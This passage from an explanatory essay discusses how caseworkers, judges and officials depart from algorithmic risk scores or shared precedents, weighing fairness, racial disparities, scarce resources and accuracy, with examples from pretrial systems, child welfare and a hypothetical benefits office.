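This is arguably still an improvement as long as an exception for one person takes nothing from others, because making the other 40 pairs poorer would help nobody. That argument is weaker when officials share out something scarce. Albright points out that judges can release more people without using up a supply, whereas an agency that allocates housing to homeless people has a limited number of places. Each generous exception there moves somebody else down the list. Exceptions may also differ by race. Riley reviews research in which judges' overrides more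 often favored white defendants, although caseworkers' overrides in child welfare may have reduced racial disparities.

A shared precedent removes the inequality but does not by itself make decisions more accurate. If the first caseworker to meet a shelter claim sets the rule for everyone, there is a 40% chance that all 100 pairs get the right answer and a 60% chance that all get the wrong one, so the average is still 40 pairs right. To raise it, the office needs a better way of choosing the precedent, such as having a manager hear the arguments on both sides. If she gets such questions right 80% of the time, the average rises to 80, and every pair is still treated alike.

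The child-welfare agency built something similar for another of its tools. Its staff score each family's situation in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and how well the carers understand the child's trauma. They do this in meetings where experienced colleagues advise the caseworker. One trained person looks after the definitions, and the agency keeps case notes with the scores so supervisors can see why a score changed. Staff told the researchers that this improved their decisions, though *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* doesn't measure the effect on families. The agency had to pay for continuing training and specialist supervision, and legal obstacles sometimes prevented it from doing what the team had agreed.

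Kentucky chose central control instead. By the time of Riley's interviews, staff in state-run call centers calculated its pretrial scores with a tool that needs no interview, which leaves less room for private definitions. Officers still write reports on defendants, and these can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Riley thinks central control has a drawback, because an officer's judgment can be useful when a defendant is unlike most people in the training data.

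The benefits office could keep some of that judgment by letting a caseworker depart from the shelter precedent if she records how the claim differs. Her note would go to the manager who maintains the precedent, who would have to decide whether the difference should count in other claims too.
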